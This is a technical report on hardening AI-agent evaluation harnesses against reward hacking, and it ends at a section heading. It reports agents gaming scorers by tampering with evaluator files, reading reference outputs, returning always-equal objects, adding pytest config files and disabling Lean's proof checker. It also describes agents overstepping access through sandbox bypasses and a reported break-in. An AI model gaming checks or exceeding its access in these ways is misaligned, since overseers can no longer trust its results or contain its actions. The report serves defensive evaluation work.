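*BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents change or build software repositories, scores submissions in a fresh container, an isolated software environment with its own files. The harness extracts the agent's changes and applies them there. It then restores every test file to its original state and runs the tests, so an agent gains nothing by editing them.

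Starting from a clean copy of the evaluator's files and adding only what the task allows the agent to submit is safer than restoring files after the agent has changed them. Restoring reverses changes only to the files the evaluator chose to restore, so a new file in the submission may survive. *CUA-SWE* (2026), in which agents repair software with a visual interface, rebuilds the application, applies the agent's patch and runs hidden tests. It keeps those tests apart from the files the agent can edit and checks that the evaluation files are intact. The patch may include configuration changes as well as source code, which is reasonable when the configuration is part of the repair, but any setting that also controls the tests would have to stay under the evaluator's control.

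The recorded score also needs protection, because a clean evaluator is of little use if it writes the score to a file the agent can replace. *sudo L7* takes the grade directly from the grading program's output and ignores any grade stored in a file the agent could modify.

Even when an evaluator scores from clean copies, hashes can confirm that those copies haven't changed and can link a result to the scoring code that produced it. *Relic* (2026), a project on teams of AI agents, hashes its evaluator's source code and stores the hash with each result. If someone changes the scoring code, later results carry a different hash, so readers can see that the old and new scores came from different evaluators.

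Checking the agent's own copy is worthwhile too. An agent that accidentally damages its working baseline may spend hours pursuing a gain that the official comparison won't confirm, and a warning during the run would save that time. If the agent deliberately edits the evaluator, the official score may still be valid, but the developers will probably want to know about the attempt.

### The RewardHackingAgents experiment

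Atinafu and Cohen tested these protections in *RewardHackingAgents*, the benchmark in which agents may edit the evaluation script and the reference code for the metric. They used three machine-learning tasks and two language models, TinyLlama and Qwen. Each run began in a fresh workspace. The software recorded the agent's patches and the files the code opened, then compared the agent's reported score with a reference score.

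There were four conditions. In the mutable condition, the agent could change everything in the workspace. The evaluator lock (evalhashlock) checked the hashes of the evaluation files and computed the reference score from untouched code. The data lock (train_deny) stopped the training code from reading held-out data. The last condition (full_locked) combined both locks.

The experimenters first wrote scripts to try each kind of cheating in every condition. This showed which kinds were possible, whether or not an agent would choose them.

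| Condition | Scripted evaluator tampering | Scripted leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Mutable | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Evaluator lock only | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Data lock only | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Both locks | Blocked | Blocked |

The language models then worked on the tasks without a script and tried to tamper with the evaluator in half their episodes. Those attempts succeeded in the mutable condition and with only the data lock, but failed when the evaluator lock was on. The software logged no attempts to use held-out data in any condition.

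Control runs, in which nothing tried to cheat, tested for false accusations, and none was labelled as tampering or leakage. In the mutable condition, though, the two scores differed without explanation in 7 of 120 runs with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. Atinafu and Cohen labelled these runs inconclusive, which was sensible because a rule that treated every difference as cheating would have wrongly accused 5.8% of the TinyLlama controls. If the runs were independent, zero false accusations in 120 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5% at the 95% level.

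The evaluator lock, alone or combined with the data lock, increased the agents' median running time by roughly 25 to 31% compared with the mutable condition. In the control runs, both locks together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the extra time to checking the hashes and computing the score a second time. But control runs need those steps too, so they may not explain the whole difference. The agents' edits could also have changed how long the programs ran.

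Neither percentage is a good guide to the overhead in a larger project. Hashing time depends on the size of the files, and the time needed to score predictions again depends mainly on the size of the test set. Longer training alone doesn't increase either, so the same checks might add very little to a twelve-hour training run. If the evaluator also retrains the candidate from scratch, as *AI4AI-Bench* does, checking could take as long as the original run.

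### How much the results can support

The table of scripted attacks is good evidence that each lock worked as intended, but its main pattern follows from the design. An evaluator lock doesn't restrict access to the held-out data, so there was little reason to expect it to stop leakage. The experiment is still a useful warning to anyone who has installed one of the protections and assumes the evaluation is secure.

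Each successful script in the table proves that a route is open, but a blocked script doesn't prove that the route is closed, because a more capable agent might find another way through. Atinafu and Cohen say that their locks don't cover some attacks, including corrupting the training data, manipulating the metric without changing the hashes, and escaping through the operating system.

The experiment also cannot separate the benefits of hashing and clean-copy scoring, because the evaluator lock used both. Clean-copy scoring is probably more important for protecting the score, because it prevents workspace edits from affecting the official result even if the hash check misses them. Testing hashes alone, clean copies alone, and both together would show whether this holds in practice.

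The finding that agents tampered in half of their episodes needs more caution, because it may reflect the experiment's two agent prompts. If the experimenters used both prompts equally often, and one always led the model to edit the evaluator while the other never did, the overall rate would be exactly one half. A different mix of prompts would then give a different rate. Chance is a less natural explanation, because 60 independent episodes, each with an even chance of tampering, would produce exactly 30 cases only about one time in ten. This doesn't prove that the prompts explain the result, but it is a reason not to treat 50% as a general rate for research agents. Atinafu and Cohen also describe their results as specific to their prompts and tasks.

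Reward hacking rates on other benchmarks are very different. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 frontier models on tasks with several kinds of shortcut, including tampering with evaluation-related functions. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The tasks and definitions differ too much to compare these rates directly with those from *RewardHackingAgents*, but the range shows how much the rate can depend on the model and setting.

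The absence of leakage attempts is also weaker evidence than it may appear. The software logged file access only within the main process, so it could miss a read by a separate program the code started. The models, which the paper's references give as TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen1.5-7B, were small by current standards, with about one billion and seven billion parameters. They worked by proposing patches, whereas many current research agents also have a command line and can explore the machine for hours. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code during METR's evaluation, which shows that newer agents do use read access this way. An evaluator who relied on the zero leakage attempts in *RewardHackingAgents* and installed only the evaluator lock would not prevent such reads.

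The small models matter less for the protection against ordinary edits. If the official scorer never reads the agent's copy of the evaluation script, changing that copy can't affect the score, however capable the agent is. A more capable agent would have to reach the clean copy, the process that runs it or the record of its result. *RewardHackingAgents* didn't test whether its locks would withstand such an attempt through the operating system, and Atinafu and Cohen name stronger enforcement at that level as future work.

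## Separating the grading environment from the agent's environment

Clean copies of the baseline and scoring code can still produce a false score if they run in an environment the agent has altered. When a harness copies its scoring script into the agent's container, the script runs with whatever libraries, programs and background processes the agent left there. A separate grading environment avoids this because the agent never has access to it and the harness copies in only the candidate.

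*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) compares several harnesses and finds that the grading environment is often only partly separate from the agent's. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, scores the candidate in the agent's own container. METR's Task Standard does the same, but runs the scoring code under a different user account. Inspect AI keeps its scoring code outside the agent's sandbox, but a scorer that has to run the agent's code typically does so inside it. The SWE-bench harness starts a fresh container but reads the result from a test log, where the agent's code can print false lines.

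### One run, phase by phase

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) models a run as six phases. The table applies them to the earlier image classifier example, now with a separate grading environment.

| Phase | What the agent's side can read | What it can write | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Installs the instructions, the training images and a working copy of the baseline |
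| Agent's work | Everything installed at setup | Its own workspace | Keeps the test images, their labels and the clean baseline elsewhere |
| Handoff | Nothing, because the agent has stopped | Nothing | Copies the declared files into the grading environment |
| Score computation | The candidate's code reads the test images | The candidate's code writes its predictions | Runs the candidate and the clean baseline, then compares their predictions with the labels |
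| Score collection | Nothing | Nothing | Takes both scores from the scoring program and subtracts them |
| Release of feedback | Whatever the evaluator releases | Nothing | Reports the gain and deletes both environments |

The weaknesses that agents exploit usually exist before the run starts. Zheng and colleagues reviewed several hundred runs, and the most common weakness they could classify was that the agent could change a file that helped determine the score. Agents tended to do legitimate work first. The median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through the run, so good behaviour early on is weak evidence about the rest. An evaluator can instead check file permissions at setup.

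The evaluator needs an exact rule for which files to transfer from the agent's environment to the grading environment. After the agent's environment stops, SplitBench, a framework by Houlamy and colleagues, compares the files in declared folders with the original versions. It lists each changed file with its hash and rejects the submission if the list exceeds a set number of files or bytes. Otherwise, it copies the changed files onto a fresh copy of the original environment. In a task to extend a programming language, the declared folder is the language's source repository, without its test files or build cache. If the agent has also replaced a system program, the replacement is not copied.

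Copying too many of the agent's files into the grading environment can undo the benefit of separation. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, moved the scoring of one software task to a fresh container but copied over the agent's whole application folder. The folder included test files, so an agent's tests could replace the real ones. Copying only the file the agent was asked to fix prevented this. On another task, a proposed fix copied too few files. It accepted all 11 stored solutions but failed a new, legitimate one because its list of files to copy left out one that the solution needed.

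The agent has stopped by the time scoring begins, but scoring may still run its code. If the candidate runs before the baseline in the same grading environment, the candidate's code could alter a library or weights file that the baseline then loads. Houlamy and colleagues found a similar flaw in a Terminal-Bench task that asks for a single program that works in both Python and C. The original tests run the Python version first, and it can replace the compiled C version with a program that prints the expected answer. SplitBench runs each test in a fresh environment without network access, then deletes that environment. A harness that reruns the baseline should give it a fresh environment too.

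During a long research project, the agent needs feedback before the end, which it can get by scoring its work on validation data in its own environment. A false score there affects only its own decisions. Showing the agent official results is riskier because repeated submissions let it choose the version that scores best on the test set, and an error log might print test labels. SplitBench reports its results only to the people running the evaluation.

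### Six ways to restrict the agent

The simplest measure is for the harness to add the test labels and scoring scripts only after the agent has stopped, so the agent can't read or edit them in advance. But if the scripts then run in the agent's container, they still depend on software the agent could have changed.

A read-only mount lets the agent read a folder from inside the container but not change it. This suits reference material the agent needs, such as the original baseline code. It is unsuitable for test labels, because the agent can still read them.

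The harness can also run the agent as an unprivileged user, since an administrator account can override most file permissions. Harbor, a framework for running agent tasks in containers, lets each task set the agent's account. The evaluator also has to restrict the permissions on the protected files, because an unprivileged user can still read a label file that is open to every user.

Programs use system calls, which are requests to the kernel (the core of the operating system), for everything from opening a file to attaching a disk. A filter can refuse the calls that a task doesn't need, and the evaluator can also remove some of an administrator account's usual powers. These restrictions make it harder to escape from a container, but they can't easily separate cheating from honest work inside it, because editing a scoring script takes the same system calls as editing a training script.

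Running the grader in a separate environment keeps the agent from accessing anything used for scoring. The drawback is that only files are copied to the grading environment. According to Harbor's documentation, the scorer can read those files but can't inspect running processes, so a task has to save everything that needs to be scored to a declared path.

Blocking the network stops the agent from downloading answers, but a complete block is often impractical because agents install software packages and may use a model on a provider's servers. SplitBench therefore allows only the domains that a task lists. It sends requests to the model through a relay, which by default refuses the provider's other services, such as web search and file storage. An agent could otherwise use those services to get around the list. The list doesn't restrict what the agent reads on an allowed domain, so an agent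 with access to a code-hosting site for one package can also read a published solution on the same site.

### BenchShield's seven dimensions

Zheng and colleagues compare such measures by sorting the ways a score can go wrong into seven dimensions. BenchShield is a software layer that checks a run against these dimensions, using records from the harness as well as the agent's transcript. The examples below apply the dimensions to a baseline comparison.

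| Dimension | What it requires | How a baseline comparison can violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Protected material stays hidden from the agent. | The agent reads the test labels. |
| Authority | The agent has no control over what the evaluator relies on. | The agent edits the baseline. |
| Handoff | Only declared material from the agent enters the scoring. | An altered library travels with the candidate. |
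| Score source | The score comes from the trusted scoring program. | The harness reads a results file that the agent wrote. |
| Failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and malformed outputs fail closed. | The baseline crashes and the harness records a zero. |
| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files don't leak protected material or affect later runs. | One run leaves test labels in a cache that the next run can read. |
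| Success criteria | A passing result means what the evaluator intended. | A shortcut in the data raises the score without a better method. |

The harness can produce evidence about the first six, such as which files were transferred at the handoff and which program produced the score. For success criteria, someone has to judge what the task was for. In BaitBench, for example, averaging the targets within each group didn't violate any file permissions, and someone had to decide that it didn't count as learning to predict.

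One exploit can violate several dimensions in sequence. Zheng and colleagues found that the most common sequence began with the agent controlling something the evaluator relied on and ended with a score taken from an untrusted source. Another frequent sequence began the same way and ended with the harness treating a failure as a pass. Either keeping the agent away from the trusted file or refusing to take the score from it could break the first sequence.

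### What each measure removes

Zheng and colleagues tested the six measures on past exploits by agents. From more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks, they selected 456 for close review and found reward hacking in 314. Those 314 runs contained 419 separate exploit episodes across 178 task packages, each consisting of a task and its supporting files. For every episode, the researchers asked whether one measure alone would have made the agent's route impossible. They counted a package as fixed on a dimension only if the measure stopped every episode that violated that dimension.

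| Measure applied alone | Share of exposed packages that it fixes |
|---|---|
| Separate grading environment | 82 to 95% on each of the first four dimensions |
| Hiding grading files until scoring | Most of the separate environment's effect on observation |
| Unprivileged agent user | About half on observation and on authority |
| Read-only task files | About a third on authority |
| Restricted system calls | 2% |
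| Blocked network access | 2% |

Only a separate grading environment fixed any packages on the handoff, score source, or release and reset dimensions. Hiding files worked on the observation dimension, which suggests that most leaks came from answer files left in the agent's environment. Removing those files is an easy first step for an evaluator who can't yet rebuild a harness around two environments.

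Read-only files helped much less than one might expect because the agent can change a library that the scoring script loads without changing the script itself. Hash checks have the same weakness. The agent could also install an import hook, which is code that runs when Python loads a module and can substitute something else for it, or make a familiar command name point to a different program. Making the libraries read-only too would block some of these methods, but many tasks require agents to install packages.

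An agent can also bypass a read-only mount through a running service. If a database supplies the test labels, the agent may be unable to edit the database's files but still able to send it an update, which the database writes with its own permissions. The candidate is another route, because the agent has to be able to write it. In one case, an agent submitted a proof file with a setting that switched off part of the proof checker.

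The 2% for network blocking is low because almost all the exploits in this collection of tasks were local. In one exception, an agent downloaded a task's hidden labels from a public repository. The share would probably be higher for tasks with more answers online. Houlamy and colleagues cite other evaluations in which agents searched the internet for walkthroughs or installed newer versions of a program that already contained the fix. Research baselines often come from published papers, so an agent with web access could find a later paper that beats the baseline. Whether using that paper counts as cheating depends on whether the task was to invent a method or to get the best result, which the evaluator should decide before the run.

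None of the measures fixed failure handling or success criteria in any package, because both depend on how the evaluator interprets a result. DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, scores submissions in a separate environment, but Houlamy and colleagues still found five attempts at one of its tasks where the tests crashed and the scorer counted them as passed.

SplitBench treats a crash, timeout or malformed output inside the grading environment as a failure by the candidate. If the container software breaks, the attempt is invalid and has no result. A harness that compares the candidate with a baseline should also report no comparison, rather than a zero, when the baseline crashes.

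Zheng and colleagues also checked the measures in a formal model, a simplified mathematical description of a run that software can search for every possible violation. In the model, a separate grading environment completely protects observation, handoff and score source. Some real packages remained exposed, which the model misses because it is less detailed than a real task. For example, it treats a submitted file as a single object, so it can't represent harmful code inside a file the agent was allowed to submit.

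### When agents attack a separate grading environment

The BenchShield figures show which past exploits a measure would have stopped, but not what those agents would have tried next. To test this with live attackers, Zeng and colleagues moved the scoring of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks into separate environments and had three agents try to pass the tasks without doing the work. Some attackers had no hints, some had a list of publicly documented exploits, and some could read the grading code. The table gives the share of successful attacks before and after the move.

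| Attacker's knowledge | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 69.9% → 30.1% | 43.5% → 19.9% | 23.2% → 19.9% |
| Documented exploits | 95.4% → 18.3% | 88.2% → 3.9% | 23.2% → 3.3% |
| Grading code | 99.3% → 96.1% | 82.4% → 89.9% | 83.3% → 78.4% |

Separation almost eliminated attacks based on documented exploits for two of the agents, and greatly reduced them for Opus 5. After separation, attackers with the list of exploits did worse than attackers without hints, probably because the list led them to try exploits that no longer worked.

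Attackers who could read the grading code did almost as well as before. They couldn't change the code, but they could look for weaknesses in its checks and build a candidate to exploit them. Many evaluators publish their scoring code so that others can verify their results, and they should expect future agents to have read it. The original transfer lists were deliberately broad, usually covering the whole working folder, so these results don't show how well a carefully chosen list would work.

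Zeng and colleagues then ran an automated loop that searched for exploits and repaired the tasks. When the loop could change both the grading code and the transfer list, Opus 5's success rate with access to the grading code fell to 63.1%. When the loop could not change the list, the rate fell only to 86.6%. The loop was much less effective without a separate grading environment. When scoring stayed in the agent's environment, Opus 5 still succeeded with documented exploits in 82.0% of attempts, compared with 5.2% when the loop started from a separate environment.

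These percentages describe agents that the researchers had asked to cheat, so they measure how easy the tasks are to exploit, not how often an ordinary agent would exploit them.

### What separation costs

Moving to separate environments had little effect on honest work in either project. In Zeng and colleagues' test, Opus 5 solved tasks legitimately in 94.4% of attempts after the move and 93.1% before. Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents convert 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE to SplitBench, and 180 of the conversions succeeded. The median conversion took just under two hours and would have cost about $10 at public prices.

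When run on the same submissions, the original scorers and SplitBench agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the test files or added tests that didn't compile. The original scorer ran whatever files the agent left, while SplitBench used the benchmark's own tests. Those 12 disagreements are a reason to prefer the separate environment.

Fourteen of the 22 tasks that didn't convert were incompatible with SplitBench's design. Some required a running service, which a copy of files can't capture, and others needed special system privileges. Four had a speed target, and SplitBench can't rely on a time measured in the candidate's environment because it assumes the candidate may control everything there.

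Separate grading may take more compute in machine-learning research than it did in these software tasks, because a grading environment that retrains the candidate needs hardware similar to the agent's. Scoring a submitted file of predictions takes much less compute, but then the evaluator can't tell which program produced the predictions.

### If the sandbox fails

All six measures depend on the sandbox and the operating system enforcing them. BenchShield assumes that the host's operating system and the container software apply the controls they report. Houlamy and colleagues make the same assumption and exclude attacks through unknown bugs in either. Such bugs are a particular concern for containers because all the containers on a machine share its kernel. An agent that exploits a kernel bug might reach the grading environment on the same machine, the clean baseline and the stored scores.

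A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it provides stronger isolation, but Houlamy and colleagues note that AI agents have found new bugs in virtual machines too. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, apparently to learn how their scoring program worked. The agents were in a security evaluation and should have been isolated from one another.

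An agent may not need a bug to get around a badly configured sandbox. Zheng and colleagues describe a run in which the service that managed the agent's container accepted commands from inside it without a password. The agent used the service to place its answer in a folder that its own account couldn't write to. A later check rejected the file, so the agent scored zero, but it had still bypassed its write restrictions. The service belonged to the evaluation platform and didn't appear in any of the task's files, so the people who wrote the task could not have found the weakness by reviewing their own work.

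A stronger sandbox wouldn't fix a harness that gives the agent too much access. If the scoring program runs in the agent's environment, the agent can alter it just as easily when that environment is inside a virtual machine. The evaluator has to decide what the agent and the scoring program may each access, then choose a sandbox strong enough to enforce those limits.

For a valuable baseline, it's safer to put the grading environment on a different physical machine and start it only after the agent's environment has shut down. An agent that escapes its container then controls a machine that doesn't hold the clean baseline or the official scores. The agent's machine also shouldn't store credentials for the grading machine, and the grading machine should fetch the candidate itself so that the agent's machine never needs write access to it.

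## Scoring submitted code without exposing the reference result

When the candidate is a program, the grading environment has to run the agent's code. Keeping a clean baseline on a separate machine doesn't protect the scorer from that code. If the harness loads the candidate into the same process as the scoring code, the two share memory. The candidate may then be able to read the reference output, the stored correct result used to check its answer, or change the scoring code as it runs.

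In Python, a function can fairly easily inspect the variables of the code that called it and replace other functions in the same program. The documentation for *PyGPUBench*, a tool for testing GPU kernels (small programs that run on a graphics chip), warns that once any submitted code has run, "the entire python runtime becomes untrustworthy".

### Three exploits by o3

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, gives three examples from OpenAI's o3. o3 is old now, but the weaknesses were in how the tasks scored submitted code, and some newer harnesses still share them.

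In one task, o3 had to write a fast GPU kernel, and the scorer compared the kernel's output with a reference output that the scorer had already computed. o3's function searched the program that had called it, found the reference output and returned it. It also disabled the GPU synchronisation that the scorer's timing relied on. A harness can keep the candidate from reading the reference output by computing it after the candidate's process has ended, or somewhere the candidate can't reach. When METR asked o3 whether its plan fitted the user's intention, it answered no all ten times, so a clearer task description might not have helped.

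Zheng and colleagues describe a similar exploit in a later run. The agent had to write a function that decides whether two mathematical answers are equivalent. The function it submitted searched the calling program for the verifier's expected verdict.

A candidate can also receive the reference output without searching for it. In KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write GPU kernels, the harness ran the reference program immediately before the candidate, so the candidate's output could occupy the memory that had just held the reference output. *Kevin* (2025) points out that a kernel could pass after computing only part of its output, because the rest of the memory already held the correct values. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that did nothing as one of the common hacks.

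*Kevin* prevents the candidate from reusing memory that holds the reference output by running the candidate first, but this order gives the candidate a chance to alter the reference program before it runs. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) instead keeps the reference output in memory until the check is complete, so the candidate can't reuse that memory by accident. If the two programs share a process, though, a candidate that searches for the output might still find it. Running them in separate processes and keeping the reference output out of the candidate's process solves both problems.

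Running submitted code in a separate process doesn't hide the reference result if the harness sends the result to that process. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another GPU kernel benchmark, runs each submission in its own process so that one submission can't affect the next. It computes the reference outputs elsewhere, but then sends them to the process that runs the submission.

In METR's second example, o3 returned an object with the right shape and type but almost no data, and redefined equality for it so that every equality check succeeded. The candidate's own code therefore determined the result of the scorer's comparison. The harness can prevent this by accepting only plain numbers and comparing them itself. *SOL-ExecBench* implements part of this fix by accepting only ordinary tensors (arrays of numbers), not types derived from them.

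The third task involved solving programming-contest problems. o3 replaced the function that evaluated its solutions with one that always reported success, then submitted a trivial program for every problem. This was possible because the candidate's code could overwrite the scoring code in memory. To prevent this, the harness has to run the evaluator in a process that never loads the candidate's code.

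### Why checks inside a shared process fall short

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* shows how checking for tampering can fail when the candidate and scorer are left together. It presents BenchJack, an auditing tool that builds exploits for benchmarks and can work with a second agent that repairs the benchmarks. One of its targets was NetArena, a benchmark of network-management tasks, most of which ran the submitted Python code inside the evaluator's process.

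The repair stopped submitted code from accessing dangerous functions. It also saved the evaluator's own functions at the start and checked after each submission that they hadn't changed. BenchJack then built an exploit that left those functions alone and changed a function in a graph library that the evaluator used to compare results. The new exploit still passed 3,487 of 5,030 tasks.

To catch every such change, the evaluator would have to list every function and value that could affect the score, including those inside third-party packages. These checks can still be useful when the candidate and scorer must share a process. *SOL-ExecBench* verifies that critical timing functions remain at their original memory addresses and has a language model review the source code, but it still observed submissions that hid compiled machine code in text strings to avoid source review.

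Public competitions test such defences harder because participants can study the scoring code. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat* (Baslak, Schultheis et al., 2026) reports that several exploits got past the verifier in GPU kernel competitions with public evaluation code. Some produced scores that were physically impossible.

### Files that act when the scorer loads them

The SWE-bench flaw mentioned earlier lets an agent's patch change the reported test results. SWE-bench applies the patch to a software repository and runs tests in the same container. Before the tests, it restores a listed set of test files to their original state. But the agent can add a configuration file that isn't on the list, so the file survives the reset. The test program, pytest, loads this file automatically, and code in it can change every reported result to a pass. BenchJack's version of the file was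 nine lines long and passed all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified without repairing anything.

The exploit adds an undeclared configuration file to the scoring, and the harness then relies on a test log from a process that the agent's code controls. An allowlist blocks that file by limiting which files the harness will accept. But the list has to include the repaired source code, which the tests load and which could interfere with pytest from inside the same process. Where the software allows it, a safer test runs the repaired program in a separate process, sends it inputs and checks its outputs from outside.

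*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses always-equal objects and test-configuration files as standard examples of reward hacking. Its other example is a solution that ends the test process early with a success code. A harness that fails closed would reject this solution because it would require an explicit result for every test.

A file or answer that looks like data can run code if the scorer reads it unsafely. For example, files in Python's pickle format, which many programs use to save objects, can contain instructions that run when the file is loaded. Zheng and colleagues looked for the weakness behind each exploit and found that 43% of cases didn't fit an existing category. In about a fifth of those cases, the verifier loaded the agent's file in a way that let the agent's code run during scoring.

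AgentBench, a collection of agent tasks, had the same problem with short text answers. In its database tasks, the grader could evaluate an answer as a Python expression. BenchJack used a single answer to replace the comparison function, so every later answer passed, for a total of 300 out of 903 tasks. The fix was a parser that accepts only literal values such as numbers and text.

### The Lean proof that switched off its own check

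Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. A small proof checker at its core examines each proof, so a grader only has to confirm that the checker accepted a proof of the right theorem, and doesn't need to understand the argument.

Zheng and colleagues describe a Lean task with a separate grading environment. The agent submitted a change to the proof's source file, and the harness applied it to a clean copy and rebuilt the project from scratch. The change included an invalid proof and turned on a debugging option that skips the proof checker, so the run received full marks. The agent could do this without touching the grading environment because the setting was in the file it was supposed to submit.

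People who work with Lean already knew about this option. Rute (2025) listed it among known exploits on the Lean community forum, along with changing the meaning of notation in a theorem and adding fake theorems. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* also cites it as an example of code that clearly serves only to circumvent the system. A harness could reject any file that contains it, but Zheng and colleagues argue that this treats only one symptom. The other exploits on Rute's list would still need their own filters.

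*Comparator*, a tool originally developed by Lean FRO, avoids this by separating the build from the check. The evaluator first writes the theorem in a trusted file. The tool then works in five steps:

1. It builds the trusted file and the submission in a sandbox.
2. It exports the theorem and the submitted proof into a plain format.
3. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the submission proves the same theorem.
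4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, the statements that a proof may assume.
5. It runs the exported proof through Lean's proof checker again.

A setting in the submission can affect the build but not this second check. Comparator also avoids loading Lean's compiled files directly, because the system maps them straight into memory and a malicious file might exploit that. *SafeVerify*, another checking tool, does read compiled files. Its documentation recommends producing them in a sandbox, because compiling a submission can run code that changes other files. The *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, which marks course assignments, uses Comparator to verify its verdicts instead of relying on results from its own process.

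Comparator still needs an accurate statement of the problem. Suppose a task asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true and lets the submitter define the answer. The submitter could define it as "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. The submission would pass every formal check, so according to Comparator's documentation, evaluators should have a person or another system review submitted definitions.

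### Rules for the handoff

These cases lead to six rules for scoring a candidate that the agent controls.

1. Accept data instead of code wherever the task allows it.
2. Rebuild the grading environment from a clean copy, adding only files on an allowlist.
3. Run the candidate in its own process, with copies of the inputs it needs and none of the evaluator's other files.
4. Compute the reference output after that process has ended, or where the process can't reach it.
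5. Pass back only plain values in a fixed format, and treat anything else as a failure.
6. Compare those values in code that the candidate has never touched.

Accepting data is the simplest option for the image classifier in the earlier examples. The agent can submit a list of predicted labels, and the harness only has to count how many are correct, but the harness must give the agent the test images. If the evaluator needs trained weights instead, a format that can hold only numbers and their shapes is safer than pickle. The evaluator also has to supply the program that uses the weights, or the submission will have to include code.

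The allowlist needs to cover settings as well as files. The Lean submission complied with the list of files but still changed how the checker worked. An evaluator can set the options in a part of the harness that runs after the build or, like Comparator, repeat the check with a program that doesn't read the submission's settings.

Running the candidate in a separate process gives limited protection if that process uses the same user account as the harness, because the candidate might still be able to read or change the harness's files or interfere with its process. A container with its own account and no network access is a better choice.

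The rule about copies comes from another case that Zheng and colleagues describe. An agent had to write a program that plans movements for a two-legged robot, and the verifier would test those movements in a physics simulation. The submitted program rewrote the simulation's robot model, reducing its mass to almost nothing, so that nearly any movement would pass the test. The program made this change during scoring, when the verifier gave it the model's location, and not while the agent was working. If the program had received a copy of the model and returned only a list of movements, the verifier could have tested them on the original model.

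### One GPU kernel under two designs

Suppose the task is to write a fast GPU kernel for prefix sums, the calculation in METR's example. Each output is the total of the inputs so far, so the inputs 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 give the outputs 3, 4, 8, 9, 14.

A weak harness does everything in one Python process:

1. It loads the agent's file.
2. It computes the reference output, 3, 4, 8, 9, 14, and keeps it in memory.
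3. It calls the candidate with the five inputs.
4. It asks whether the returned object equals the reference output.
5. If the answer is yes, it records a pass.

The agent's code can run as soon as the harness loads the file, so it may replace any function that later steps use. In step 3, the candidate can search for the reference output. In step 4, Python may use the returned object's own equality method to compare it with the answer.

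A strong harness runs the candidate and checks the result in separate places:

1. After the handoff, it copies the one permitted source file into a fresh container and draws random inputs, here 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.
2. A process in the container receives those numbers, runs the candidate and writes its outputs to a file.
3. The harness copies out the file and deletes the container, which ends anything the candidate left running.
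4. It checks the file's length. Five 32-bit numbers take up 20 bytes, so any other length is a failure.
5. It converts the bytes into numbers and rejects infinite or undefined values.
6. It computes the reference output from its own copy of the inputs, in a process that has never loaded the agent's code.
7. It compares the two lists and records the result.

If the harness tests several sets of inputs, it should finish all the candidate's runs before computing any reference output.

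| What the submission does | Weak design | Strong design |
|---|---|---|
| Searches memory for the reference output | Can pass | Fails, because the reference output doesn't exist yet |
| Returns an object that equals everything | Can pass | Fails, because the harness reads only numbers |
| Replaces the comparison function | Can pass | Fails, because the change affects only the candidate's process |
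| Leaves most of the output unwritten | Can pass if it reuses the right memory | Fails, because that memory never held the answer |
| Ends the process with a success code | Can pass if the harness trusts the code | Fails, because the output file is missing |
| Calls an existing library routine | Passes | Passes |

The comparison in step 7 has to allow for rounding, since GPU programs can add numbers in different orders. A common rule accepts a candidate's value c for the reference value r if

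|c − r| ≤ a + b × |r|

where a is an absolute tolerance and b a relative one. If both are 0.001, the final output may differ from 14 by up to 0.015. Loose tolerances can let a useless kernel through. If a were 0.1 and every correct output were about 0.05, a kernel that returned only zeros would pass. *SOL-ExecBench* rejects all-zero outputs when the correct result is nontrivial. For many of its problems, it sets tolerances by running the reference program repeatedly on random inputs and adding a 25% margin to the absolute tolerance that this requires.

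### What the strong design still trusts

The strong design depends on the container, the operating system and the GPU driver to isolate the candidate from the harness, and on the small amount of code that reads the output file. That code is much easier to review than an entire Python process, but a bug in it could still give the candidate access to the harness. If the reference program is wrong, the harness will reject correct kernels and accept those with the same error. The inputs also have to be unpredictable and varied, or a candidate could store the answers in advance or handle only the cases it expects.

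Checking the output also doesn't show how the candidate produced it. In the table's last row, a library routine returns the right prefix sums, but the task was to write a new kernel. *KernelBench v0.1* lists this substitution among its common hacks, and *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* inspects the source code for it before compiling. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for Huawei's AI chips, can also configure its evaluation machines to stop a submission from passing the work to an installed routine that already does the same job. If the evaluator only wants the fastest correct program, though, using a library may be acceptable.

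Speed is harder to measure from outside. According to PyGPUBench's documentation, the timer for very short kernels has to run in the same process as the kernel. The tool therefore puts its main timing code in a compiled extension, which is harder to tamper with than Python. It writes results to a file that the submission can't reopen, and a clean process reads them afterwards. The submission still shares memory with the timing code, but according to the documentation, a language model is unlikely to produce a sophisticated low-level attack. That assumption is risky now that AI agents have found new bugs in virtual machines.

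*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) times a complete language-model system that uses the new kernel, and runs the timer and the accuracy check in separate processes that the kernel can't reach. This measures the kernel only indirectly, because its effect on the total time also depends on how much of the system's work it does.

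## Comparing running times with a frozen baseline

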